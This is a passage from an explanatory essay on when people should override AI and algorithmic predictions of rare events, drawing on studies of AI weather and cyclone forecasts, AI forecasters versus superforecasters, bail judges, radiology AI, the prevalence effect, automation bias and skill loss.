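The physics-based model predicts records more readily than Aurora, so it misses fewer of them but raises more false alarms. Biegert and colleagues found that the models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about records, though Pangu-Weather's contained somewhat less. The models differed mostly in how readily they predicted an extreme, so which one is better depends on whether a miss or a false alarm does more harm.

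AI models underpredict extremes partly because they give a single number. Suppose the record high is 40°C and tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 41°C or 35°C. A model trained to minimise squared error should predict the average, 38°C, which hides the 50% chance of a record. Newer AI systems instead produce dozens of possible forecasts, called an *ensemble*, from which users can estimate probabilities.

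The ranking on heat reversed when the forecasts were ensembles, with AI ahead of the physics-based model. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, studied forecasts for 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the two AI ensembles. The better AI ensemble was also well calibrated, with about 97 records for every 100 that its probabilities implied. The AI ensembles' lead was smaller against measurements from weather stations. They missed about half the records, while the physics-based ensemble missed 62% to 63%.

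The study covers one year and one variable, and Wessel and colleagues don't rule out failures beyond the range of the training data. A local heat record is often a regional gray swan at most, since many other places get hotter than the place that set it.

Results for cyclones are more mixed. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that the leading AI ensemble located about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 more accurately than the physics-based ensemble, but still underestimated peak winds. A more specialised system predicts strength better. According to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, this model, trained partly on a database of historical cyclones, forecasts track, intensity and size about as accurately as leading operational models do a day later. The labelled outcomes in that database seem to have supplied much of what general weather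 data lacked.

A model can also outperform other methods overall but do worse in the rare cases that matter. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall from 2020 to 2024, but not the rare tracks that turn suddenly.

Several of these models underestimated how extreme the weather would be. So if such a model predicts something close to the most severe case in its training data, someone deciding whether to override it has a reason to prepare for worse. A physics-based forecast that disagrees with the model is a better reason than a hunch, because it has a different source of error.

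### How AI forecasters compare with the best people

AI systems that forecast politics, economics and disease rely heavily on written material. The human standard for such forecasts is the *superforecaster*, a person selected for a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench test, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

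Some ForecastBench questions are about data series such as share prices, where a machine's ability to look up a lot of data helps. Others come from prediction platforms and more often require judgment about one-off events. A system from Cassi AI was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the platform questions.

In spring 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on 99 questions. The professionals led by 1.25 points a question, which was not statistically significant, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. If the bots give a 50% chance to something that then happens, a forecaster who gave it 61% leads by about 20 points, and one who gave it 50.6% leads by about 1.25. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

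Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares current AI systems with a human baseline from 2024, when superforecasters, who normally work in teams, worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The institute acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable with time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had apparently published no results by early December.

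Metaculus's tournament answers much of this objection. Its professionals were forecasting in 2026, had three days for each question, and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots came close to matching them without seeing those forecasts or the discussion.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy prediction markets. When ForecastBench's organisers showed GPT-4.5 the market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that, by 11 August, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the prices they were given, after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest. Copying a good price is a sensible way to forecast, but a system that does it gives no independent warning when the market is wrong.

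The objection about time is harder to answer. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says that the questions scored so far skew towards the shortest horizons, and that AI does best when feedback comes quickly. Metaculus's spring questions all resolved between January and May.

Some of the skills these tests measure should carry over to rarer events. A forecaster of pandemics also has to find a relevant base rate, gather evidence and avoid overreacting to news. But the tests can't show whether a forecaster would recognise the start of something that happens once in decades. Suppose one system gives each of 297 unlikely disasters a chance of 1 in 1,000, and another gives each 1 in 10,000. The first system's forecasts imply an average of about 0.3 disasters, and the second's about 0.03. If none happens, as is most likely, their scores will be almost the same, although one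 rated the danger ten times higher.

Short-term questions may even reward forecasters for favoring the status quo, a habit that hurts in rare cases. Metaculus tells its own bots in their prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for a question about the next three months, but it also makes a forecaster slower to believe that a few dozen pneumonia cases are the start of a pandemic.

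Still, these results remove one common argument for overriding AI, because an official can no longer assume that the best human forecasters are clearly better than the best systems on questions that resolve within months. There is no comparable evidence about whether people or AI systems are better at forecasting events that happen once in decades.

### Right on average and right every time

A system that watches for a rare event has to make the same judgment many times, so even a small error rate adds up. If a warning system is right on 99.9% of quiet days and its errors are independent, the chance of a year without a false alarm is 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%.

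Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of reliability in *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best AI models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 85.8%. Part of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right only 89% of the time.

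The same five models got every family right at least once in four attempts. So in about one family in seven, a model gave both right and wrong answers. Someone can notice such a conflict by repeating or rewording a question, which is one of the few ways to spot a possible error without knowing the correct answer or the outcome.

Repeating a forecast reveals only errors that vary between runs. In the cyclone experiment, five separately trained copies of the depleted model, each run from 51 slightly different starting points, all underestimated Hurricane Lee, so repeating the forecast would have made an official more confident in the wrong result.

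Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly's test, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. People constantly practice seeing what is in front of them and get quick feedback on it. When a person sees that the system has miscounted something in a picture, that intuition meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, even if the decision that depends on the picture is rare.

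### Stable and unstable worlds

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues in *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022) that complex algorithms do best in stable, well-defined situations with plenty of data. In unstable situations, simple rules often do better, because a complex model fits details of the past that don't last.

His best-known example is Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate current flu levels from people's searches. In spring 2009 it underestimated the first wave of the swine flu pandemic, which arrived outside the usual flu season. Google revised the model, but David Lazer and colleagues reported in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that the revised version had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. People's searches had changed, partly because Google kept changing its search service.

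In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (2022), Gigerenzer and three colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a simple rule. The rule predicts that the share of doctor visits due to flu this week will equal the most recent figure available. The rule was more accurate.

However, that comparison is based on average error. The winning rule reports an outbreak only after it appears in the figures, so it could never give a warning, just like a device that always displays "no attack".

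Newer evidence supports part of Gigerenzer's claim. Weather has stable physics and abundant data, and AI ensembles now lead even in forecasting record heat. But stability is not enough if the training data doesn't cover the case. The depleted cyclone model failed under the same stable physics because its data lacked the severe form of the mechanism.

The claim looks too strong for politics and economics, which are much less stable. AI forecasters have matched or nearly matched the best people on short-range questions. Neither they nor the superforecasters have clearly beaten the simple rule of copying the market price. Copying the price is simple, but the price itself combines the judgments of many traders.

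The physics of a missile attack stays the same, but the plan can change, because an attacker who knows what a warning system learned from has a reason to attack differently.

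## How overrides have done where outcomes can be checked

Nobody can count how often people are right to overrule a warning of nuclear attack. But in courts and hospitals, people overrule algorithms every day, and researchers can often find out whether the person or the algorithm was right.

The psychologist Paul Meehl began this line of research with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a parolee would reoffend. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the information, while mechanical prediction uses a formula or fixed rule, so the same facts always give the same answer. Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better.

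*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) reviewed 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no real difference. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Experienced clinicians did no better against them than inexperienced ones, and clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview.

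These results are strong evidence against replacing a formula with a person, but weaker evidence against overrides, because most of the studies compared a person alone with a formula alone. A person who sees the formula's answer and overrides it only occasionally could in principle do better than either alone.

### Broken legs

Meehl gave an example of when a person should override a formula. Suppose the formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. A *broken-leg cue* is a rare, decisive fact about the present case that the model does not take into account.

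The trouble is that people find too many of them. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl (1989) concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* that when clinicians are free to override a formula, their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. Some arithmetic shows how easily this happens. Say a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 900 right. Ten of its errors involve a real broken leg, and someone who overrides only those ten raises the total to 910. But suppose the same person also overrides 50 other predictions because of details that only seem important, such as the professor looking tired. The formula would have been right about 45 of those, so the person corrects 5 and spoils 45:

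900 + 10 + 5 − 45 = 870

This person spotted every real broken leg and still did worse than the formula. Thirteen imaginary broken legs would have been enough to cancel the benefit of the ten real ones. Imaginary ones are easy to find because almost every case has something unusual about it.

### Bail judges

An American bail judge decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 such judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. The law there let judges consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. An algorithm scored this risk from facts such as age and criminal record, and recommended detaining about 16% of defendants. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases, releasing 54% of the people it would have detained and detaining 12% of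 those it would have released.

To find out whether the overrides were any good, the researchers had to deal with the problem of the personnel manager from section 1. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody learns whether the judge was right to detain them. Judges also differ in leniency, and a strict judge may see little misconduct simply because she releases few people. The researchers' solution had three steps:

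1. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the misconduct rate of those people with that of the 80% whom the algorithm rated safest.
2. Judges had detained some of that safest 80%, so the researchers had to estimate what those people would have done. The court assigned cases more or less at random among the judges on a given shift, so every judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and others released fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for this group against the misconduct rate of the people released, drew a line through the points and extended it to 100%, where no outcomes would be hidden.
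3. They repeated this for a range of risk scores, which gave the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at every release rate they needed.

The method depends on extending the line correctly, but other ways of doing so gave similar results.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. An estimated 69% of the judges (standard error 14 points) did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

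The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Luck doesn't seem to explain the differences, because judges' results in the first half of their cases had a correlation of 0.64 with their results in the second half.

The better judges overrode the algorithm at least as often as the others. The two groups did not differ noticeably in experience, politics or legal training, although former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. Both groups responded in much the same way to the facts the algorithm used. Angelova and colleagues built a model to predict each group's decisions from those facts alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions and the worse judges underperformed theirs, so whatever else the judges were responding to helped the first group and hurt the second.

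The better judges' results probably didn't come from their impressions of defendants' character, because judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. The report contained facts that the algorithm did not use. The worse judges reacted more strongly to a missing telephone number or an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct, and less to warnings from pretrial officers, which did predict it. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others put more on demographic factors such as race.

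The worse judges also overreacted to shocking cases. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they became 5.6 percentage points less likely to release unrelated defendants over the next four shifts, but the better judges hardly changed.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict these results. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The judge saw a risk assessment in a random half of the cases. Seeing it did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, but following it automatically would have made them worse, by imposing cash bail on more people who would not have been arrested again. The language model Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge.

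But the two studies measure different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and compared how well judges and the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with the assessment's recommendations at its own, stricter threshold. An algorithm can rank people well and still recommend detaining too many. If so, the remedy is to change the threshold, which requires no intuition about individual defendants.

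### Lung scans

Radiologists have a much better record with overrides than bail judges. Researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York, examined 32,501 scans for blood clots in the lungs, made between September 2021 and February 2023. The radiologists had access to the output of an AI tool from Aidoc and agreed with it on 97.8% of scans. Chest specialists reviewed the disputed scans and sided with the radiologist in 88.7% of them. The specialists backed the radiologist in 85.6% of cases where the radiologist had rejected an AI alarm, and in 89.8% of cases where the radiologist had reported a clot that the AI had not flagged. The study appeared in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* and is summarized in Iversen (2026), *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*.

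The reviewers were also radiologists, so they may have missed some of the same things as their colleagues. They examined only the cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed, so a clot that both missed was never counted as an error.

An earlier version of the results was less favourable to the radiologists. In *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, Carey describes a 2024 conference talk on the same number of scans. The talk reported 708 disputes, with the AI right in 163 (23%). At the paper's rate of 11.3%, the AI would have been right in only about 80. Neither account explains the change. The definition of a clot may have changed, since AuntMinnie's *Large study finds benefit for AI in acute pulmonary embolism* describes the conference study as about acute clots, while the paper also covers chronic ones. The paper's figures are the ones to use, though which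 side counted as right depended on the reviewers' standard.

The 88.7% also does not mean that radiologists are better than AI at finding clots. They could see the AI's answer, so they could adopt it whenever it convinced them, and the disputes are what remained. Disputes look very different when radiologists haven't seen the AI's answer. For *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, researchers ran an AI system on the scans of 3,316 patients after radiologists had already reported on them. The radiologists had missed 60 clots and raised 9 false alarms, while the AI missed 23 and raised 2. Reviewers checked only the disagreements, so all 94 errors were in disputed cases, and the AI was right in 69 of them:

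69 / 94 ≈ 73%

Radiologists won about 27% of disputes when they didn't know the AI's answer, compared with 89% at Northwell, where they did. We would expect this gap if seeing the AI's answer leads radiologists to drop weak disagreements and keep strong ones. Some of it may have other causes, since the patients and possibly the software were different.

The Northwell tool is also old. By November 2026, Aidoc was testing a system that drafts whole radiology reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Radiologists' success against the 2021–2023 tool may not carry over to its successors.

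Overrides can also be checked against a later scan of the same patient instead of a colleague's opinion. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed another hospital system that adopted AI for the same diagnosis. Only 3.8% of patients had a second scan within 30 days. Where the radiologist had overridden the AI to diagnose a clot, neither the radiologist nor the AI found one on 54% of the second scans. This suggests that many of those overrides were wrong, but treatment may have dissolved some of the clots in the meantime, and patients who need a second scan aren't typical. The study also found that some radiologists rejected half of the AI's alarms while others accepted nearly all of them, even after years of use, so they can't all have been using the right threshold.

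### People and AI together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding AI helped when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was more accurate.

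Those experiments used systems that are now several generations old, and the average hid successful combinations even then. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) describes newer research in which AI improved radiologists' detection of brain aneurysms. For lung clots, a 2026 study at three hospitals, *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, counted these errors:

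| | Missed clots | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7 | 36 | 43 |
| Radiologists alone | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Radiologists with AI | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The combination worked because the AI and the radiologists made different mistakes that were easy to correct once pointed out. The AI sometimes mistook lymph nodes for clots, an error a radiologist can recognise. The radiologists more often overlooked clots, which are easier to confirm when software has marked the place. In both cases the radiologist could settle the disagreement by looking again. An official who disagrees with a forecast of a market crash has no comparable evidence to check.

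Easy corrections may partly explain why radiologists do so much better than bail judges. But a clot is already there when the radiologist looks for it, whereas a judge has to predict what someone will do over the coming months, so the radiologist has more valid cues and better feedback. Detecting missiles differs from predicting a market crash in the same way, except that missile officers have had no real cases to learn from.

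### If a cue is reliable, why not give it to the machine?

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that even a good record of overrides doesn't justify letting people continue to make them. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one. They have to judge whether it is dangerous from its movements, its timing and what is normal in the area. Santoro's argument, the *codification dilemma*, is that if those cues are systematic enough to guide the soldiers, engineers can in principle put them into a model, and the override isn't needed. If they aren't, the soldiers are relying on intuition shaped by stress and fatigue, which we shouldn't trust with a decision about killing people.

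Santoro also answers the objection that every battle is too new for a model to have learned from. He asks why one tired person would do better in a situation that a system trained on extensive data can't handle.

Engineers may not have added everything they could, which weakens the first half of the dilemma. Researchers eventually wrote down the cues the nurses in section 2 used to recognise infections, but ignoring the nurses until then would have been a mistake. Attempts to write down a skill can also fail. When Angelova and colleagues gave their model of the better judges the extra facts from the written reports, it still reproduced little of those judges' advantage over the algorithm, although the estimates were imprecise.

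The usual reply to the second half is that a cue can be reliable but too rare to program. Engineers could add broken legs to the cinema formula, but they would also need to add burst pipes, lost glasses, newborn twins and many other exceptions. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of decisive exception and each occurs once in 100,000 cases. About 1% of cases would then contain an exception, or about 100 in a data set of 10,000, but any particular kind would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in that data set at all. A formula can't learn a weight for an exception that isn't in its data, but a person can work out from general knowledge, without having seen a case, that a broken leg will keep someone from the cinema.

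This reply works well when the machine is a formula with a fixed list of inputs. It is weaker against a modern language model, which also has general knowledge and would probably predict that the professor will stay at home if someone mentioned the broken leg. A person's main advantage over such a system is having information the system lacks. Santoro's conclusion allows for this, since he specifically rejects relying on overrides by a hurried operator who has no more information than the system.

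### What the good overrides have in common

The first candidate is *information that the system lacks*. It explains the broken leg and seems to explain the better bail judges. It isn't always necessary, because the radiologists who correctly rejected AI alarms were mostly looking at the same images as the AI and reading them better. But we know they read them better only because reviewers checked. Without such a check, we couldn't tell whether someone had read the same evidence better than the system. Anyone can, however, check a claim to have extra information against a list of the system's inputs, even if the outcome is never known.

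It also helps if the person can *name a reason*. If someone says "That is a lymph node," a colleague can look and agree or disagree. An unexplained hunch can have value too, as the Belgian doctors showed, but researchers learned this only by comparing the doctors' answers about thousands of children with hospital records. For a single hunch about a nuclear attack, a stated reason may be the only part that someone else can examine. They can check whether it is true and whether the system already took it into account, even if they never learn the outcome.

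*Rarity of use* has the clearest mathematical support. A person can't correct more errors than the system makes, so if the system is wrong in 1% of cases, anyone who overrides it in more than 2% must be wrong in most of those overrides, however skilled they are. (This assumes yes-or-no decisions and errors that are equally bad.) Angelova and colleagues cite research in which hiring managers who often overrode recommendations ended up with worse hires. But among the bail judges, the good and the bad overrode about equally often. Keeping overrides rare limits the damage a poor judge can do, but it doesn't show which judges are good. Anyone can count overrides without knowing outcomes, but the limit depends on the system's error rate, which is uncertain for rare events.

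A bad override can still pass all of these checks. A judge who detains someone for having no telephone number has information the algorithm lacks, can name her reason, and may do this only rarely. But she misjudges how much the missing number matters, and the researchers could see that only because they had outcomes for thousands of released defendants.

When an event has no known past outcomes, people have to use knowledge gained elsewhere to judge how much a cue matters. If a technician phones the warning centre to say that he has just fed test data into the system by mistake, staff can see why that matters without a record of past nuclear attacks. An officer who says only that the alarm feels wrong may also be right, but gives colleagues nothing to check.

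## What rarity does to the person on watch

To override a warning system, an officer has to notice that something is wrong and be willing to say so. Long uneventful stretches make both less likely, so an officer can have the authority and good reason to override and still not do it.

### Missing what hardly ever appears

Psychologists have studied this in visual search, which means looking through an image for a particular kind of object. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in simulated X-ray images of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This rise in misses as targets become rarer is called the *prevalence effect*.

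Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast screening over nine months, so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where cancer was common. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* gives the miss rates as 30% in the clinic and 12% in the later session.

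The rarity of a particular kind of target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A health agency that sees familiar outbreaks every week could similarly overlook one that starts in an unfamiliar way.

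People might miss rare targets because they become worse at telling them from everything else, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity greatly increased the evidence people demanded, but did not reliably change how well they could distinguish targets.

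To see how this raises misses, suppose a screener mentally gives every bag a suspicion score. Harmless bags average 0, bags with a weapon average 3, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The screener opens every bag that scores above some threshold. Out of 10,000 bags, 100 contain a weapon:

| Threshold | Weapons missed | Harmless bags opened | Total errors |
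|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% | 7% | 668 |
| 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 92 |

The screener sees equally well in both rows. The higher threshold causes far fewer errors overall, which makes it a sensible habit in most searches, but it also lets through more than four times as many weapons. If only one bag in a million contained a weapon, the threshold with the fewest total errors would be:

1.5 + ln(999,999) / 3 ≈ 6.1

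A screener who used it would miss 99.9% of weapons, so they would be hardly more useful than the device in section 1 that always displays "no attack". People don't do this calculation, but the experiments suggest that their thresholds move in the same direction.

Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate the effect for radiologists, who seldom learn right away whether they were correct. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and broaden their definition of the target as it becomes rarer.

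A missile-warning officer is probably closer to the laboratory volunteers than to the radiologists. No alarm so far has been followed by missiles landing, so the officer promptly learns that each one was false. But nobody has measured the effect for anything nearly as rare as a nuclear attack, and few of the studies tested rates below 1%. The smaller studies also reported larger effects, which may mean that journals were less likely to publish weak results.

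People may miss rare targets because their minds wander, as well as because their threshold is higher. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a T among Ls and asked them after a quarter of the searches whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering explained the misses better than rarity did. They still conclude that rarity probably has some direct effect. They also suspect that their questions kept people more alert than usual, which would make mind wandering seem less common than it normally is.

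Those volunteers could look at each image for as long as they wanted. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts such searches with older vigilance experiments, in which people watched for brief signals. Watching live sensor readings may be more like the vigilance experiments, because a person whose mind has wandered can't always look again.

### When a machine is watching too

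The prevalence effect occurs even when people work without a machine. When they use one, they may also show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated output and overlook what it did not flag. This bias may have contributed to the incident in section 1 in which officers believed a false report about a Chinese ship's cargo.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. Students also followed wrong recommendations from the aid when gauges they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

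With repeated false alarms, by contrast, people learn to ignore the machine. James Bliss and colleagues found in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995) that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. That policy is dangerous when true alarms are rare. The smoke alarm in section 1 was right about once in 105 soundings, so a householder who responded at that rate would have only about a 1% chance of responding to a real fire.

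These tendencies affect an override in different ways:

| | If the system raises an alarm, the person may | If the system is silent, the person may |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence effect | Doubt that the danger is real | Find nothing either |
| Automation bias | Accept the alarm unchecked | Overlook what the system missed |
| Distrust after false alarms | Ignore the alarm | Trust the silence less |

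An officer could therefore wrongly trust an alarm or wrongly dismiss it. When the system is silent, the prevalence effect and automation bias both favour doing nothing, which makes it especially hard to start an action that the system doesn't call for.

Knowing something about AI doesn't necessarily help people judge its advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, saw advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change it. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and Horowitz and Kahn didn't randomly assign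 how much each person knew about AI, so the result doesn't show that a short course on AI would make officers worse at judging its advice.

### Learning or complacency?

Working with the same AI for years can change how often people disagree with it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed 389 radiologists over 117,063 lung scans, including 62,915 from after their hospital system adopted AI. In the first year with the AI, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it reported. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then roughly stabilised. When the AI reported no clot, they disagreed in 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

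The radiologists may have learned from experience that the AI's alarms were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them properly. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which happened, and that hospitals may also have encouraged agreement to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits.

A made-up example shows why the explanations look alike. Suppose 12 of the AI's 100 reports of clots are false. Radiologists who reject 30 of the reports are dismissing at least 18 real clots, so if they later reject only the 12 false ones, they have learned. Now suppose 30 of the reports are false. Radiologists who reject exactly those 30 are right at first, but if they later reject only 12, they are accepting at least 18 false alarms. The rejection rate falls from 30% to 12% in both cases. To tell them apart, someone has to find out how many of the AI's reports were false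 without relying on either the AI or the radiologist who saw its answer.

The study contains some indirect evidence. Patients' death rates hardly changed, and radiologists diagnosed clots in about 10% of scans both before and after they began using the AI, but a modest number of mistakes that cancelled out wouldn't show up in either figure. The radiologists who disagreed most (the 95th percentile) rejected about 65% of the AI's positive findings at first, 30% by year two, and about 50% by year five. That doesn't look like a steady increase in deference, although different people may have been in that group each year.

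The rejection rate is also a poor measure of how carefully someone checked. The software recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over an AI alert to look at it. One group did this for 8% of alerts and another for 45%, but both agreed with about 81% of the AI's positive findings. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group was bypassing the AI, while the second was examining its evidence and finding reasons to reject it.

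An independent check would require specialists to reread a random sample of scans without seeing the radiologist's or the AI's answer. The sample would have to include scans on which the two agreed, because most of a complacent radiologist's errors are in those scans. Specialists couldn't check a forecast of a pandemic or a crash this way, because they wouldn't know the answer either.

### Losing a skill

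A person who still checks the machine's work may gradually get worse at checking. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied this at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). The centres had introduced AI that points out growths in the bowel, but doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI.

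The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop. The doctors may also have found fewer adenomas because there were fewer to find, since nobody knows how many each group of patients had. Still, there is reason to worry when the detection rate falls six percentage points within months among doctors who had done thousands of colonoscopies.

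A missile-warning officer has no experience of real attacks but knows ordinary days in detail, and that knowledge is the best basis for a feeling that something is odd (section 2). If an AI system interprets the ordinary readings and the officer sees only its summaries, that knowledge may fade, and new officers may never acquire it. The loss could go unnoticed for years, because the system would handle ordinary days well.

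### Planted cases and rehearsals

Airports have a partial substitute for real events. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. This makes targets less rare and lets the airport measure how many its screeners miss.

Getting people to miss fewer targets is harder. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce the prevalence effect, including making people work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only one that helped was interrupting long stretches in which targets were rare with short bursts in which they were frequent, and giving feedback during the bursts. It also increased false alarms, as expected from the screener's table above, because a lower threshold catches more weapons but also stops more harmless bags.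 *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases improved cancer detection no more than having two people read each scan.

Caruso and colleagues describe another experiment, in which researchers falsely told people they had missed targets. This made people more willing to report a target. In a mammography experiment, exaggerated feedback about misses reversed the usual bias. These results suggest that expectations about rarity cause much of the effect, but an agency would struggle to deceive its staff for their whole careers.

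People can also learn the wrong thing from planted cases. If a screener sees one planted weapon in every 50 bags and one real weapon in every million, the planted ones outnumber the real ones by 20,000 to 1. The screener will become good at finding planted weapons, which helps only to the extent that real ones look like them. Image libraries can include weapons that police have seized, but there are no sensor readings of a large nuclear attack to copy.

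Planting fake threats is also more dangerous in a warning centre than at an airport checkpoint. A screener who mistakes a fake gun for a real one delays one passenger, but an officer who mistakes a fake attack for a real one may pass the alarm upward before anyone says it was a test.

Simulators avoid that danger, and airline pilots have used them for decades to practise emergencies that most will never face. Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how well this works in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). They put 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gave them emergencies from their regular training, such as an aerodynamic stall and an engine failure at take-off. The pilots responded correctly and similarly when the emergencies came in the usual way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies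 came unannounced. Casner and colleagues concluded that some of the training had produced memorised routines tied to the training situation.

The pilots remembered what to do in a stall, but the usual training hadn't required them to recognise one without warning. Exercises for nuclear or pandemic emergencies may have the same gap, since participants usually know that something is about to happen. They can learn whom to call, how long each step takes and what a broken sensor looks like. Teaching them how suspicious to be is harder, because an attack is likely during an exercise and extremely unlikely on an ordinary night.

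Casner and colleagues recommend varying the emergencies in training and making them surprising. That should help officers who have to veto a false alarm, because instructors can reproduce many real equipment faults exactly. It helps less with recognising an attack, since instructors have to invent what one would look like.

### Do oversight rules ask too much?

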